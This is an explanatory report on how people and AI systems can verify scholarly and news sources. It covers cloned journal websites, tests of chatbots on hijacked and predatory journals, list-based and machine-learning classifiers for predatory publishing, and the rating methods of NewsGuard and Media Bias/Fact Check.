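A citation in a good journal can make a fake paper look respectable, as may have happened with bixonimania. A model that learns the claim from the citing article has little chance of detecting the fake, because it is given the article and not the site behind the reference.

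### One hijacking, signal by signal

Forgers used to leave the largest publishers alone, partly because so many researchers know their sites. In 2024 a company named Springer Global Publication, which has no connection with Springer Nature, produced much better copies. Retraction Watch found that the company had cloned 13 journals from publishers including Elsevier, Springer and the American Medical Association. The copies even included the cookie-consent pop-ups. The visible difference was the web address, since Elsevier's journals are at sciencedirect.com and the copies were at sciencedirects.com.

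*ClaimMirage* (2026), which examines how language models judge web addresses, calls misspelling a brand's name in an address typosquatting. Combosquatting means adding a word to the name, as in example-login.

Four kinds of outside record help expose such a copy. The ISSN register lists journals with their numbers and publishers. Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs, records who registered each one. A WHOIS lookup gives a web address's registration date and sometimes its owner's name. The publisher's website links to its genuine journals. The table shows how these records apply to the clone of the *American Journal of Ophthalmology*, an Elsevier title.

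| Signal | On the cloned site | In an outside record | What a forger can fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and ISSN | The real title, with 0002-9394 and 1879-1891 | The ISSN register gives both numbers to the genuine journal | The numbers on the page, but not the register's entry |
| Design | A close copy of Elsevier's | No record to consult | All of it |
| DOI | 10.70706/j.ajo.2024.261.315 | Crossref's data link the prefix 10.70706 to Springer Global Publication | A made-up DOI, a borrowed one or a real one under the forger's own prefix |
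| Web address | sciencedirects.com | WHOIS gives a registration date of 18 September 2024 | An older history, by taking over a lapsed address |
| Publisher's link | Elsevier's name and styling | Elsevier's own site leads to sciencedirect.com | Links from the clone to Elsevier, but not the reverse without a break-in |

A matching ISSN is almost no evidence that a site is genuine, though a wrong one would be a useful warning. A real journal's site will nearly always show the right number, and so will a competent clone, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Many rows of the Checker list the same ISSN for the fake and the original. One forger even put the ISSN of the journal *Consultant* in the fake site's address, consultant-00107069.com.

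A DOI link can work even when the site is fake. A DOI starts with 10, a full stop and a number that belongs to the organisation registering it. That organisation chooses what follows the slash. Springer Global Publication wrote "j.ajo.2024" there, in the style Elsevier uses for this journal, but it could not use Elsevier's usual prefix, 10.1016. The working link showed only that some member of Crossref had registered the DOI. Cruder clones print DOIs that begin with 12, 16 or 20, which can't be real. Others print a DOI that belongs to a different paper, so an assessor should follow the link and check that it leads to the right one.

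Papers in two of the cloned journals had DOIs containing the year 2023, but the company registered its own web address and sciencedirects.com only in September 2024, so it may have been inventing back issues.

A recently registered web address is weaker evidence that a site is a clone when the assessor knows nothing else about the journal. In an invented example, there are 20,000 genuine journals and 400 clones. All the clones have addresses less than three years old, but so do the 5% of genuine journals that have moved in that time. A rule that flagged every address under three years old would catch all 400 clones and also 1,000 genuine journals, so only about 29% of the flagged sites would be clones. A recent registration is much stronger evidence when the site claims to be an Elsevier journal, because Elsevier has published its journals at one well-known address for many years and has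 no obvious reason to put a single title somewhere else.

After Retraction Watch contacted Springer Global Publication, it removed the links to the cloned papers from its website, and Crossref later suspended the company's membership. Other clones can take longer to remove. Abalkina says Springer's lawyers are effective at closing clones, but a copy of Elsevier's *Journal of Informetrics* was still running after she reported it. The owners of many clones register anonymously, and some companies that sell web addresses won't act without a court order.

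### What chatbots said about hijacked journals

Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis Unreliability of ChatGPT for Journal Evaluation*, gave ChatGPT the addresses of the hijacked journals listed on the Checker on 8 July 2023 and asked for its opinion of each site's quality and authenticity. ChatGPT recommended about 30% of them as reputable. The team submitted the paper that September, so the answers came from a model available in 2023. The team does not report the version, the number of addresses or whether ChatGPT could search the web.

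One of the addresses was hfsp-journal.org, which used the name of the Human Frontier Science Program, an international organisation that supports life-science research. ChatGPT answered that the journal was authentic, with rigorous peer review, expert editors and a place in several reputable databases. When the researchers asked directly whether the site was hijacked, it replied that it knew of no evidence for that. Its answer described a journal with a certain name and publisher but did not mention the address. The Human Frontier Science Program had posted an alert about the fake journal on its own website, so checking there would have corrected the mistake.

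The hijacked-journal part of this test contained only fakes, so a chatbot that labeled every address as fake would have scored perfectly. The results can show how often ChatGPT missed a fake, but not how often it would mistake a genuine journal for one.

The team also built a small chatbot using OpenAI's technology and a collection that included papers about hijacking and an updated list of hijacked journals. It correctly answered the questions that ChatGPT had got wrong. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since the collection contained the answers. It shows that a chatbot can look up a known clone, which is simpler than recognising a new one.

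Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025) designed a fairer test in *Benchmarking AI chatbots*. They used 21 known hijacked medical journals and 10 that investigators had only recently detected, along with the genuine version of each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen, Perplexity and Claude to give general information about hijacked journals, identify hijacked sites and verify legitimate ones.

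The chatbots could explain what a hijacked journal is, but they could not reliably identify either the fakes or the originals. Copilot did best but still made errors. The researchers concluded that chatbots might inadvertently promote the fakes.

The recently detected clones were valuable to the design because a chatbot has to examine the site or consult a record to identify them, while it can identify an old clone by repeating a published list. But there were only ten, so a single answer changes the score on them by ten percentage points. The abstract gives an overall verdict but no scores, model versions or search settings. The journal received the paper in March 2025, so the chatbots are at least a year and a half old, and their ranking may no longer hold.

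The benchmark appeared in the journal *Diagnosis*, which is itself on the Checker and has a clone at diagnosisj.com. Someone who asked a chatbot whether *Diagnosis* is reliable would need to say which site they meant.

### Wrong addresses for banks and copied news sites

A chatbot can also send people to the wrong web address before any forger is involved. Netcraft, a company that sells protection against fake websites, tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Its researchers asked the GPT-4.1 family, OpenAI models from April 2025, where to log in to 50 well-known brands, using everyday wording such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains (the part of a web address that someone registers). Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered or had no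 active content.

Netcraft's 34% is a share of the distinct domains the models gave, so it doesn't support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. The correct domain counts once however often a model gives it, while each new wrong domain adds to the total, so the share of wrong answers could be much lower than 34%, or higher. Netcraft also has a commercial interest in alarming results and does not state whether the models could search the web.

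The unregistered domains are still dangerous, because if a model keeps suggesting the same nonexistent address, a criminal can register it and wait for visitors. Netcraft found that smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, and suggests this is because they appear less often in training data, a problem niche journals share.

Perplexity, a search engine that answers questions with a language model, made a similar error despite using live search. When asked for the Wells Fargo login page, it listed a fake above the bank's own site, at the top of its results. The fake was hosted on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. It would have passed a check of the domain's age because the domain was Google's. This single case doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that live search can return a working fake where a model relying on memory might have invented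 a dead link.

News sites face the same kind of imitation. Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed in 2022, copied the look of *Der Spiegel*, *The Guardian* and other outlets and published false articles under their names. Its addresses differed from the real ones mainly in the ending, such as .ltd in place of .de. Readers have fewer ways to spot a cloned news site than a cloned journal, because news articles don't normally have DOIs. They can still check the address and look for the article on the outlet's own site, where a genuine one should appear.

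### Why search needs an outside record

A search tool gives a model access to more pages, some of which may be forged. Orduña-Malea reports that cloned journals sometimes rank above the genuine ones on Google because their owners work hard at search optimisation. Editors asked Google to remove or demote the clones and got no reply. Pallás and colleagues used estimates of web traffic and found that hijacked journals attract researchers mainly through email, search engines and AI tools. A system that opens the first search result for a journal's title may therefore repeat the clone's description of rigorous peer review, with a citation.

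Reading the site more carefully doesn't solve this, because the forger supplies all the evidence on it. *Unveiling the Predators* (2026) mentions an earlier attempt to classify journals as hijacked or genuine from data on their own websites, using a decision tree (a program that works through a series of simple tests). Such a program can catch careless forgers, but anyone who learns which features it tests can change them. The copies of Elsevier's pages would presumably have scored well on most measures of design and content.

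A better check starts from the journal's name and ignores the links on the suspect page. The assessor finds the publisher in the ISSN register, goes to that publisher's site and follows its link to the journal. The address there should match the suspect one exactly. A system that can run code can compare the two addresses letter by letter, which catches differences that people easily miss, such as an extra "s". It can then look up the article's DOI in Crossref to see who registered it and where it leads.

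*ClaimMirage* describes PhishLLM, a program that detects fake login pages on a similar principle. It uses a language model to recall which domain belongs to a brand, checks the answer with a search, and examines how the page behaves. Relying only on recall would reproduce the errors in Netcraft's experiment, and relying only on search could reproduce Perplexity's.

The assessor should also search the Checker for the site's exact address. Searching by title is not enough, because entries list the genuine journal's title as well as the clone's. A matching address is strong evidence that the site is fake, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that it is genuine, since a clone may operate for months before anyone reports it.

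Even records the forgers don't control can be wrong. For 34 of Abalkina's 67 journals, Scopus listed the clone as the home page. A publisher's own address can also lead to the wrong site. According to Help Net Security's *Brief hijack makes Elsevier domains redirect to LAPSUS$ “Chapter II” page* (2026), attackers redirected three Elsevier addresses for at least 78 minutes on 21 September 2026, including the portal where researchers submit manuscripts. Visitors saw a taunting message from a group using the name of a known hacking gang, but an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed could have shown them a convincing copy of the real site.

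It therefore helps to check records kept by different organisations. A forger who fools Scopus with an email has not changed the ISSN register or the publisher's website, so agreement among these sources is stronger evidence than agreement among several pages that the clone's owner may have written. The evidence is weaker if one record copies another, as when a library catalogue takes its links from Scopus.

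A small print-only journal may have no website, no DOIs and a publisher that closed years ago, which leaves little to compare with a site that claims to be the journal's. A librarian could examine a printed issue or phone the society that produced it. A chatbot usually can't, so it should say that it found no independent confirmation of the site.

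## Telling reputable journals from predatory ones

Jane's article on vitamin infusions could have appeared on the genuine website of a journal that never vetted it. An assessor who knows which journal published a paper still needs to find out how that journal handles submissions.

An AI system can judge whether a journal is predatory from what it learned about the journal in training, from the journal's website or publication record, or from lists of journals that people have compiled. Researchers usually score the first two methods by comparing their answers with the lists, so errors in the lists can lead researchers to misjudge whether an answer is correct.

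### What makes a journal predatory

The definition that Grudniewicz and colleagues agreed in 2019, which *Unveiling the Predators* quotes in full, describes predatory journals and publishers as entities that put their own interests ahead of scholarship. It adds four signs, joined by "and/or":

- false or misleading information
- departures from the best editorial and publishing practices
- a lack of transparency
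- aggressive and indiscriminate requests for papers

The "and/or" in the definition leaves it unclear how many signs a journal must show to count as predatory. Outsiders also have to infer whether a journal puts self-interest first, since that is a motive. A small society's journal might show two of the signs, a confusing website and poor editing, because a single volunteer runs it.

*Unveiling the Predators* objects to sorting journals into predatory and legitimate because the boundary is fuzzy and the "predatory" label can damage the reputations of authors and reviewers as well as journals. In a 2022 report quoted by The Journalist's Resource, the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, described a spectrum from deceit and the fraudulent use of established names to questionable practices by reputable outlets. Teixeira da Silva and colleagues propose ten grades borrowed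 from credit ratings, from AAA for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Fränti (2024), in *What is wrong with MDPI*, supports a suggestion to look for particular kinds of unethical behaviour in any journal.

Looking for specific practices would suit a chatbot well. It could tell a reader that a journal names no editors and promises acceptance within three days, and the reader could check both claims. Most tests of AI systems still sort journals into two categories, reputable and predatory, because the answers are easier to score.

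### What the lists contain

Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, started a watch list in 2008. He took it down in January 2017, probably because of legal pressure from publishers it listed, and an anonymous scholar now maintains a copy. The company Cabells sells access to a watch list and an allow list. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) is a free allow list, but it covers only open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors instead.

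Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2019), in *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing*, compared these lists as they stood in December 2018.

| List | Kind | Journals | Publishers | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list (updated copy) | Watch | 1,404 | 1,205 | An anonymous academic |
| Cabells watch list | Watch | 10,671 | 473 | Company employees |
| Cabells allow list | Allow | 11,057 | 2,446 | Company employees |
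| DOAJ | Allow | 12,357 | 5,638 | A small staff and over 100 volunteers |

Only 234 journals were on both Beall's list and the Cabells watch list. This understates the overlap, because Beall's list of journals omits those from publishers he listed separately. Of the publishers on the Cabells list, 62.5% were also on Beall's. A chatbot that doesn't find a journal on Beall's list should therefore search for its publisher too.

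Seventy-two journals in the comparison were both in DOAJ and on at least one watch list. One of them, the *International Journal of Nanomedicine*, was on Beall's list and both allow lists. Cabells later told the researchers that the watch list they had bought contained errors. When they repeated the analysis with the amended list, in *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022), the overlap fell from 72 journals to 61. The errors accounted for 11 of the 37 journals that had appeared both in DOAJ and on the Cabells watch list.

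The researchers suggest other reasons for the remaining conflicts. A journal may meet some of the criteria for both kinds of list for years. It may also have met an allow list's easy requirements while neglecting peer review, or its practices may have changed. *Unveiling the Predators* reports, for instance, that Web of Science removed 86 journals from its main index in 2023. A model whose training data ended before then could still describe them as indexed.

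When several watch lists include the same journal, the evidence against it may be weaker than it seems. Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Predatory publishing lists*, found ten lists, ranging from 24 journals to 29,020. Four drew mainly on a list by one librarian, Beall. If a journal is on all four, its entries could all reflect his opinion, and by the formula for agreement the repeats add almost no evidence. Only one of the ten lists had clear rules for removing a journal. Some of the review's authors belong to the Kscien Organization, which runs one of the lists, so they had an interest in how it compared.

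### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon tested 304 open-access journals by sending them versions of a seriously flawed study he had invented. Kakamad and colleagues report that 157 accepted it, 98 rejected it, and 49 were inactive or still considering it. The acceptance rate was 52% across all the journals and 62% among those that reached a decision. Wyatt (2019), in *Preserving the Open Access Benefits*, adds that only 36 journals sent back reviews that recognised the flaws, and 16 of these accepted the paper anyway.

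Bohannon took his journals from Beall's list and DOAJ, so his results also tested the lists. According to Fränti, 84% of the journals on Beall's list that reached a decision accepted the paper, as did 54% of those in DOAJ. The acceptance rate for Beall's list was thus only about 1.6 times the rate for DOAJ. Fränti thinks DOAJ might do much better today.

An allow list can miss bad reviewing because it mostly checks what a journal publishes about itself, and a publisher can post an excellent review policy without following it. Strinzel and colleagues classified 40 DOAJ criteria. Four concerned peer review, and for those the allow lists appeared to rely on information from the journals. Beall made a similar complaint about DOAJ, according to *Predatory journals and meetings in forensic sciences*.

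Stings test how a journal behaves. In one that Wyatt describes, researchers submitted the résumé of a fictitious, unqualified scientist to 360 journals and asked for a place on each editorial board. A third accepted. But stings are slow, and of the ten lists that Kakamad and colleagues reviewed, only Kscien's uses them. A chatbot can at most look up the results of past stings.

Bohannon's sting doesn't show that subscription journals would have done better, because he didn't send them any papers. He also sent only one paper to each journal he tested, so an acceptance may have been a rare lapse by a usually careful editor.

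### Asking a chatbot what it knows

The simplest way to check a journal with an AI system is to ask whether the journal is predatory. In *Can ChatGPT identify predatory biomedical and dental journals?*, Al-Moghrabi, Arqub and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about 400 journals drawn from Beall's list, unsolicited emails, Web of Science and DOAJ. ChatGPT correctly classified 92.5% of the predatory journals and 71% of the legitimate ones. A university archive received the paper in mid-January 2024, so the model was almost certainly from 2023, and current models may do better or worse.

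The paper's abstract also states that ChatGPT was "30.2 times more likely to correctly classify a predatory journal". This can't be right as written, because 92.5% is only 1.3 times 71%. The number appears to be an odds ratio. If there were 200 journals of each kind, which fits the reported accuracy of 0.82, ChatGPT labelled 185 predatory journals as predatory and 15 as legitimate. It labelled 58 legitimate journals as predatory and 142 as legitimate. The calculation is then:

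(185 ÷ 15) ÷ (58 ÷ 142) = 30.2

For someone warned about one journal, the likelihood ratio is more useful. It is 92.5% ÷ 29%, or about 3.2, so a warning should multiply the odds that the journal is predatory by about 3.2, not by 30.

The reliability of a warning also depends on what share of the screened journals are predatory. Suppose ChatGPT screened 1,000 journals, of which 100 were predatory. At these rates it would flag about 92 of the predatory journals and 261 of the 900 sound ones, so only 26% of the flagged journals would be predatory. If half the journals were predatory, as in the test set, the figure would be 76%. If 10 of the 1,000 were predatory, it would be 3%.

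ChatGPT would be more reliable when it called a journal reputable. If 100 of 1,000 journals were predatory, it would call about 647 reputable, and only seven or eight of those would be predatory. A journal's chance of being predatory would therefore fall from 10% to 1.2% once ChatGPT had called it reputable.

It is harder to tell what ChatGPT relied on. Copies of Beall's list have been on the web for years, so the model may have learned the list during training. If so, the test measured how well the model recalled the list for those journals. The journals from unsolicited emails make a better test of judgement, though a journal that sends spam isn't necessarily predatory.

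ChatGPT might have raised the false alarms because it knew little about some small journals and judged them by their generic titles. Researchers could check this by repeating the test and reporting results separately for well-known and obscure journals. They should also report whether the model used search, because the reasons ChatGPT gave most often concerned the transparency of a journal's processes and policies, which it could not have inspected from memory.

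### Classifying a journal by its website

A program can also judge a journal by features of its website. Wyatt reports a study by Shamseer, who compared more than 90 predatory journals with a similar number of legitimate open-access ones.

| Feature | Predatory | Legitimate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors on the home page | 66% | 6% | 11 |
| Distorted or unauthorised images | 63% | 5% | 13 |
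| Promotion of a bogus impact factor | 33% | 3% | 11 |
| Editors whose affiliations could not be verified | 73% | 2% | 37 |

(A real impact factor is the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles.)

Each of these ratios is well above ChatGPT's 3.2. They can't simply be multiplied, because a publisher who doesn't check spelling probably doesn't check images either.

On websites made before 2020, predatory journals had spelling errors 11 times as often as legitimate ones. *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that poor language and crude design are no longer reliable signs, since generative AI can quickly produce polished sites and convincing policies. If predatory journals had spelling errors as rarely as legitimate ones, the ratio would fall to 1 and spelling would no longer help tell them apart. Checking a journal's editors on their universities' websites should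 stay useful for longer, because it doesn't rely on the journal's own pages.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *An open automation system for predatory journal detection*, built a program that looks for telltale words and phrases. They collected text from the sites of 833 journals on watch lists and 1,213 on allow lists, then compared eight classification methods. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It scored 0.98 on a measure called F1:

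F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only when both precision and sensitivity are high. The program caught 98.2% of the predatory journals, so its precision must have been about 98% too.

Teixeira da Silva and colleagues then tried the program on the FT50, a list of 50 prestigious business journals chosen by the *Financial Times*. According to *Unveiling the Predators*, the program flagged 44 of them (88%) as suspected predatory journals. If Chen's test data had the same mix of journals as the whole collection, the original score implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, or less than one false alarm in 50 journals.

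The program had probably learned something other than journal quality. *Unveiling the Predators* reports that the program's examples of legitimate journals came from DOAJ and a site run by the Berlin Institute of Health. DOAJ accepts only open-access journals and requires them to explain their policies, so their sites are likely to mention licences, author fees and reviewing procedures. Many of the FT50 are long-established subscription journals with no reason to advertise in those terms. A program that treated such words as signs of legitimacy could score very well on Chen's data and still fail on the FT50.

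Alternatively, the program may have collected too little text from large publishers' sites to judge them. Both explanations are guesses, but adding subscription journals to the legitimate training examples would test the one about vocabulary.

Ateeq and Al-Khalifa obtained an F1 of 0.96 with a different program and 9,866 journals. They too used DOAJ and Beall's list, along with text from the journals' websites, so their score needs the same kind of outside test before anyone relies on it.

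### Classifying a journal by its publication record

*Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (Zhuang, Liang and Acuna, 2025) added data about articles, authors and citations. A publisher can rewrite its website faster than it can change who has published in the journal and who cites those authors.

According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*, researchers trained a model on 12,869 journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) and 2,536 that DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. They then applied it to 15,191 journals listed by Unpaywall, a directory of free research articles, and it flagged 1,437. The researchers concluded that 1,092 of these were questionable and 345 were false alarms. They estimated that the model had missed about 1,780 questionable journals.

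These figures give a precision of 1,092 ÷ 1,437, or 76%, and a catch rate of 1,092 ÷ (1,092 + 1,780), or 38%. The false-alarm rate among sound journals was only about 2.8%.

These figures are all estimates. Lius explains in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* that the team used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. In these tests, about 75% of the model's warnings were correct, which implies that it correctly flagged more than 1,000 journals. Human experts also reviewed a subset of the flagged journals, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals*. The number of missed journals is probably the least certain figure, because a full count would have required people to examine almost 14,000 journals that the model had not flagged.

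The model and ChatGPT made opposite kinds of error. The table applies their estimated error rates to a group in which 10% of journals are predatory.

| | ChatGPT (2023) | Zhuang and colleagues' model (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predatory journals flagged | 92.5% | 38% |
| Share of sound journals flagged | 29% | 2.8% |
| Chance that a flagged journal is predatory | 26% | 60% |
| Chance that an unflagged journal is predatory | 1.2% | 6.6% |

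A warning from the publication-data model deserves attention, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a journal is reputable. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different journals, and a journal that DOAJ has removed may not meet everyone's definition of predatory. Enssib, a French school for librarians, notes that users can adjust the model's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the model then misses more problematic journals.

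Physics World reports that dubious journals tended to publish unusually many articles, and their authors had many affiliations and often cited themselves. The last authors on their papers also tended to have a low h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.) Jennifer Byrne, a research-integrity investigator who was not involved in the work, said that a combination of many features might be harder for journals to game.

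Some of these features could also count against honest journals. A journal for early-career researchers will have authors with low h-indexes, and specialists in a tiny field may have few people to cite except themselves. *Unveiling the Predators* describes work by Wu and colleagues, who found that models using such measures need separate calibration for different disciplines. Acuña wants human experts to make the final decision. He founded a company that sells AI tools for research integrity, so he has a commercial interest in this kind of screening.

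### Combining lists automatically

*Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) presents a less ambitious tool, a free program that searches existing lists and shows the user what it found in each. The program's sources include DOAJ (now over 22,000 journals), an archive of Beall's list, an Algerian ministry's list, and databases from Kscien and Retraction Watch.

The program first standardises the journal's name, so that "J. Comput. Sci." matches "Journal of Computer Science". It then searches all its sources at once. If the journal is on a recognised list, the program reports that result with high confidence. Otherwise it looks for patterns in publication data. More than 1,000 papers a year or fewer than 0.5 citations per paper counts as a warning, and so do missing abstracts and reference lists. If there is still too little evidence, it returns UNKNOWN.

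Answering UNKNOWN is a good way to handle an unfamiliar journal, because it prompts the user to ask a librarian or examine the editorial board. A chatbot could do the same. The models in the studies above mostly had to choose between two labels, so they gave one even to journals they knew nothing about.

The program's confidence increases when independent sources agree, but some of its sources are not independent. Kakamad and colleagues name Beall's list as the main source for Kscien's, so the program's confidence could be too high for a journal on both lists. Florath has not yet published a full test of the program's accuracy, and he warns that it may miss sophisticated fraud such as newly hijacked journals.

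A chatbot with search could do much of this work, but it probably couldn't open the Cabells watch list without a subscription. Strinzel and colleagues could not afford to update their comparison in 2022 because the price had risen tenfold. If a chatbot tells Jane that it found no warnings about a journal, it should also say which lists it could search.

### Scoring a journal by its articles

A reader may also want to compare two honest journals. Universities already use rankings for this, based on expert opinion or citations. Thelwall and Kousha, in *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT*, propose another measure, the average quality score ChatGPT gives the articles a journal published in a given year. They acknowledge there is no gold standard for journal quality, so they can only compare their results with existing rankings.

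Thelwall (2025), in *ChatGPT ranking of business and management journals with article quality scores*, tested whether the quality scores GPT-4o mini gave to articles could be used to rank journals. British universities had submitted the articles, which dated from 2014 to 2020, to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of research. For 43 journals with enough data, he calculated how closely the average scores correlated with two expert rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

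| Ranking method | Correlation with the Chartered Association of Business Schools ranking | Correlation with the Australian Business Deans Council ranking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT article scores | 0.438 | 0.510 |
| SCImago Journal Rank (based on citations) | 0.664 | 0.360 |
| Average REF scores of the submitting departments | 0.717 | 0.583 |

ChatGPT's scores agreed moderately with the experts and much more closely (0.830) with the ranking based on departments' REF scores. That ranking places a journal higher if it attracts authors from strong departments, which is a reasonable but indirect measure of its quality.

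GPT-4o mini probably was not just repeating the reputations of journals it recognised. In Thelwall's other test of the same model, it seldom identified the journal from an article's title and abstract. It may have responded to the writing instead. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) examined 99,277 articles from the same national assessment and found that, in many fields, long and complicated abstracts were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' scores. The researchers did not test whether the wording caused the higher scores. If it did, a publisher could raise its journals' scores by having a chatbot make every abstract longer and more complicated.

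None of this shows that article scores can detect predatory journals. British universities had chosen these articles to represent their work, so the 43 journals were presumably respectable. A fake paper may also have an impressive abstract.

### New, regional and non-English journals

Some reputable journals are more likely than others to be mistaken for predatory ones. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* found that only 9.32% of the 418 open-access journals in its sample were in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). Absence from the directory is therefore normal for an African journal and is very weak evidence that it is predatory.

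Florath expects more UNKNOWN results for legitimate journals in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe, especially those in local languages. Fränti notes that a journal may be missing from Finland's own ratings because no Finnish researcher has published in it. A language model trained mostly on English text has a similar bias, since its training data may include far more about a famous American journal than about a sound Indonesian one, which may not appear at all.

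Some regional journals have also appeared on watch lists. *Erratum for Strinzel et al.* (2021) names Turkey's *Cumhuriyet Science Journal* and Brazil's *Estudos de Psicologia (Campinas)* among the journals that were on both Beall's list and DOAJ. A chatbot that repeated Beall's judgement of them without mentioning the DOAJ listing would mislead its user, though the listing doesn't prove that Beall was wrong.

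A new journal has no citations or track record, and its publisher may be small. Wyatt says that databases and funders presumed small independent publishers were fraudulent, and that this once held back the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The journal later became the most cited in medical informatics.

Low fees can mislead too. In Shamseer's comparison, the typical predatory journal charged $100 and the typical legitimate one $1,865. Byrne points out that good papers appear in questionable journals because some researchers can't afford mainstream ones.

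Mislabeling a journal can also harm the authors who publish in it. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* (Eykens, Guns and colleagues, 2019) describes how Flanders screens articles for questionable journals as part of its research funding system. If a university used a chatbot for this screening at the 2023 error rates, it would wrongly flag 29 of every 100 sound journals.

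### High-volume publishers

The hardest cases are publishers that peer-review submissions but accept a great many of them. MDPI and Frontiers are the usual examples. Frontiers was on both Beall's list of predatory publishers and the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) when Strinzel and colleagues compared the two lists.

Critics of MDPI point to its size and to how often its journals cite one another. Fränti reports that its journal *Applied Sciences* had 2,165 editorial board members, compared with 234 associate editors at the more specialised *Pattern Recognition*. He thinks a broad journal with many submissions may need a board that large. He also reports that the editor-in-chief of MDPI's *Nutrients* wanted to raise the rejection rate from about 55% to between 60% and 70%, but the company's chief executive objected that the journal should publish every paper that was good enough.

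Fränti sides with the executive. He thinks selective journals create the demand that MDPI meets. He imagines 1,000 papers, 300 of them valid. The best journal accepts 100 valid papers, the next accepts 20% of the remaining valid ones, the next 30%, and so on. After five rounds, 34 valid papers still have no publisher. The example assumes that journals reject valid papers for reasons such as lack of novelty and that authors keep trying. It doesn't show that a high-volume publisher accepts only valid papers. Fränti concedes that his experience as an author, reviewer and editor may have biased him.

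Simple rules work badly for telling reputable journals from predatory ones. Thelwall's test of whether models can name an article's journal included 7,976 articles that *Energies*, an MDPI journal, published in a single year. That is almost eight times the volume that Aletheia-Probe treats as a warning sign, but some respected journals also publish thousands of papers a year. Citation measures may make a suspect journal look reputable. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *What makes a journal questionable?*, found that many journals on an early-warning list from the Chinese Academy of Sciences ranked highly by impact factor. The list included several MDPI titles. According to Fränti, one analyst thought the list's real purpose was to reduce the fees that Chinese authors paid to foreign publishers.

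Finland's experts rate some MDPI journals as qualified and others as not, so a single verdict on the publisher would be too broad. If someone asks about an MDPI paper, a chatbot should look up the journal's rating and say who gave it.

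## Rating news outlets and other websites

Jane might also have read about vitamin infusions on a health news site. News sites have no peer review and no directory like DOAJ, so even when an assessor knows that a site is genuine and not a clone, they need another way to judge the outlet. A few organisations pay people to rate outlets. Researchers test AI systems by comparing the systems' ratings with these human ratings, so it matters what the human ratings measure.

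### How professional raters score an outlet

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists rate news and information sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
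| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst drafts the rating and asks the site for comment if it seems likely to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and the company's chief executives then review the draft. NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. According to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, the company used to show a red icon for those sites and a green one for the rest, but now displays the score instead.

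NewsGuard awards points for good conduct as well as accuracy. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria and passed the other seven would score exactly 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A site that published nothing false could score 55 and count as unreliable if it never posted corrections, mixed opinion with news, and did not disclose its owner, its advertising or its editor. Few real sites are likely to fit either description, but a score near the cut-off is a poor measure of how often a site is wrong. NewsGuard also admits a weakness in its system, which is that professional outlets in dangerous places lose 5 points for withholding reporters' names to protect them.

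Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* sets a minimum sample of ten headlines and five full stories per outlet. Reviewers score four categories from 0 (best) to 10 (worst) and combine them:

factuality score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Suppose an outlet has never failed a fact check but scores 5 for sourcing, 10 for transparency and 8 for one-sidedness. Its total is 0 + 1.25 + 2.5 + 0.8 = 4.55, which earns the label "Mixed". In a separate credibility rating, the least politically biased outlets get 3 points and those on the left or right get 1, so a partisan outlet loses 2 points however accurate it is.

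Other credibility measures also involve a lot of judgement. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* describes how an analyst turned the French magazine *Courrier International*'s written descriptions of its sources into numbers. A source got 0.75 if the description didn't mention its credibility, and 1 if it used a phrase such as "newspaper of record". UMSI CSMR, a University of Michigan centre, combined NewsGuard's ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. Its *Iffy Quotient Whitepaper v2* acknowledges that its own categories rest on "imprecise criteria and fallible human judgments".

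The ratings also apply to whole sites. Microsoft gives the example of the *Seattle Times*, which has a perfect NewsGuard score but, like most newspapers, often publishes opinion pieces. A high score for Jane's news site would not mean that anyone had checked its story on infusions.

### What nine models knew about 7,523 websites

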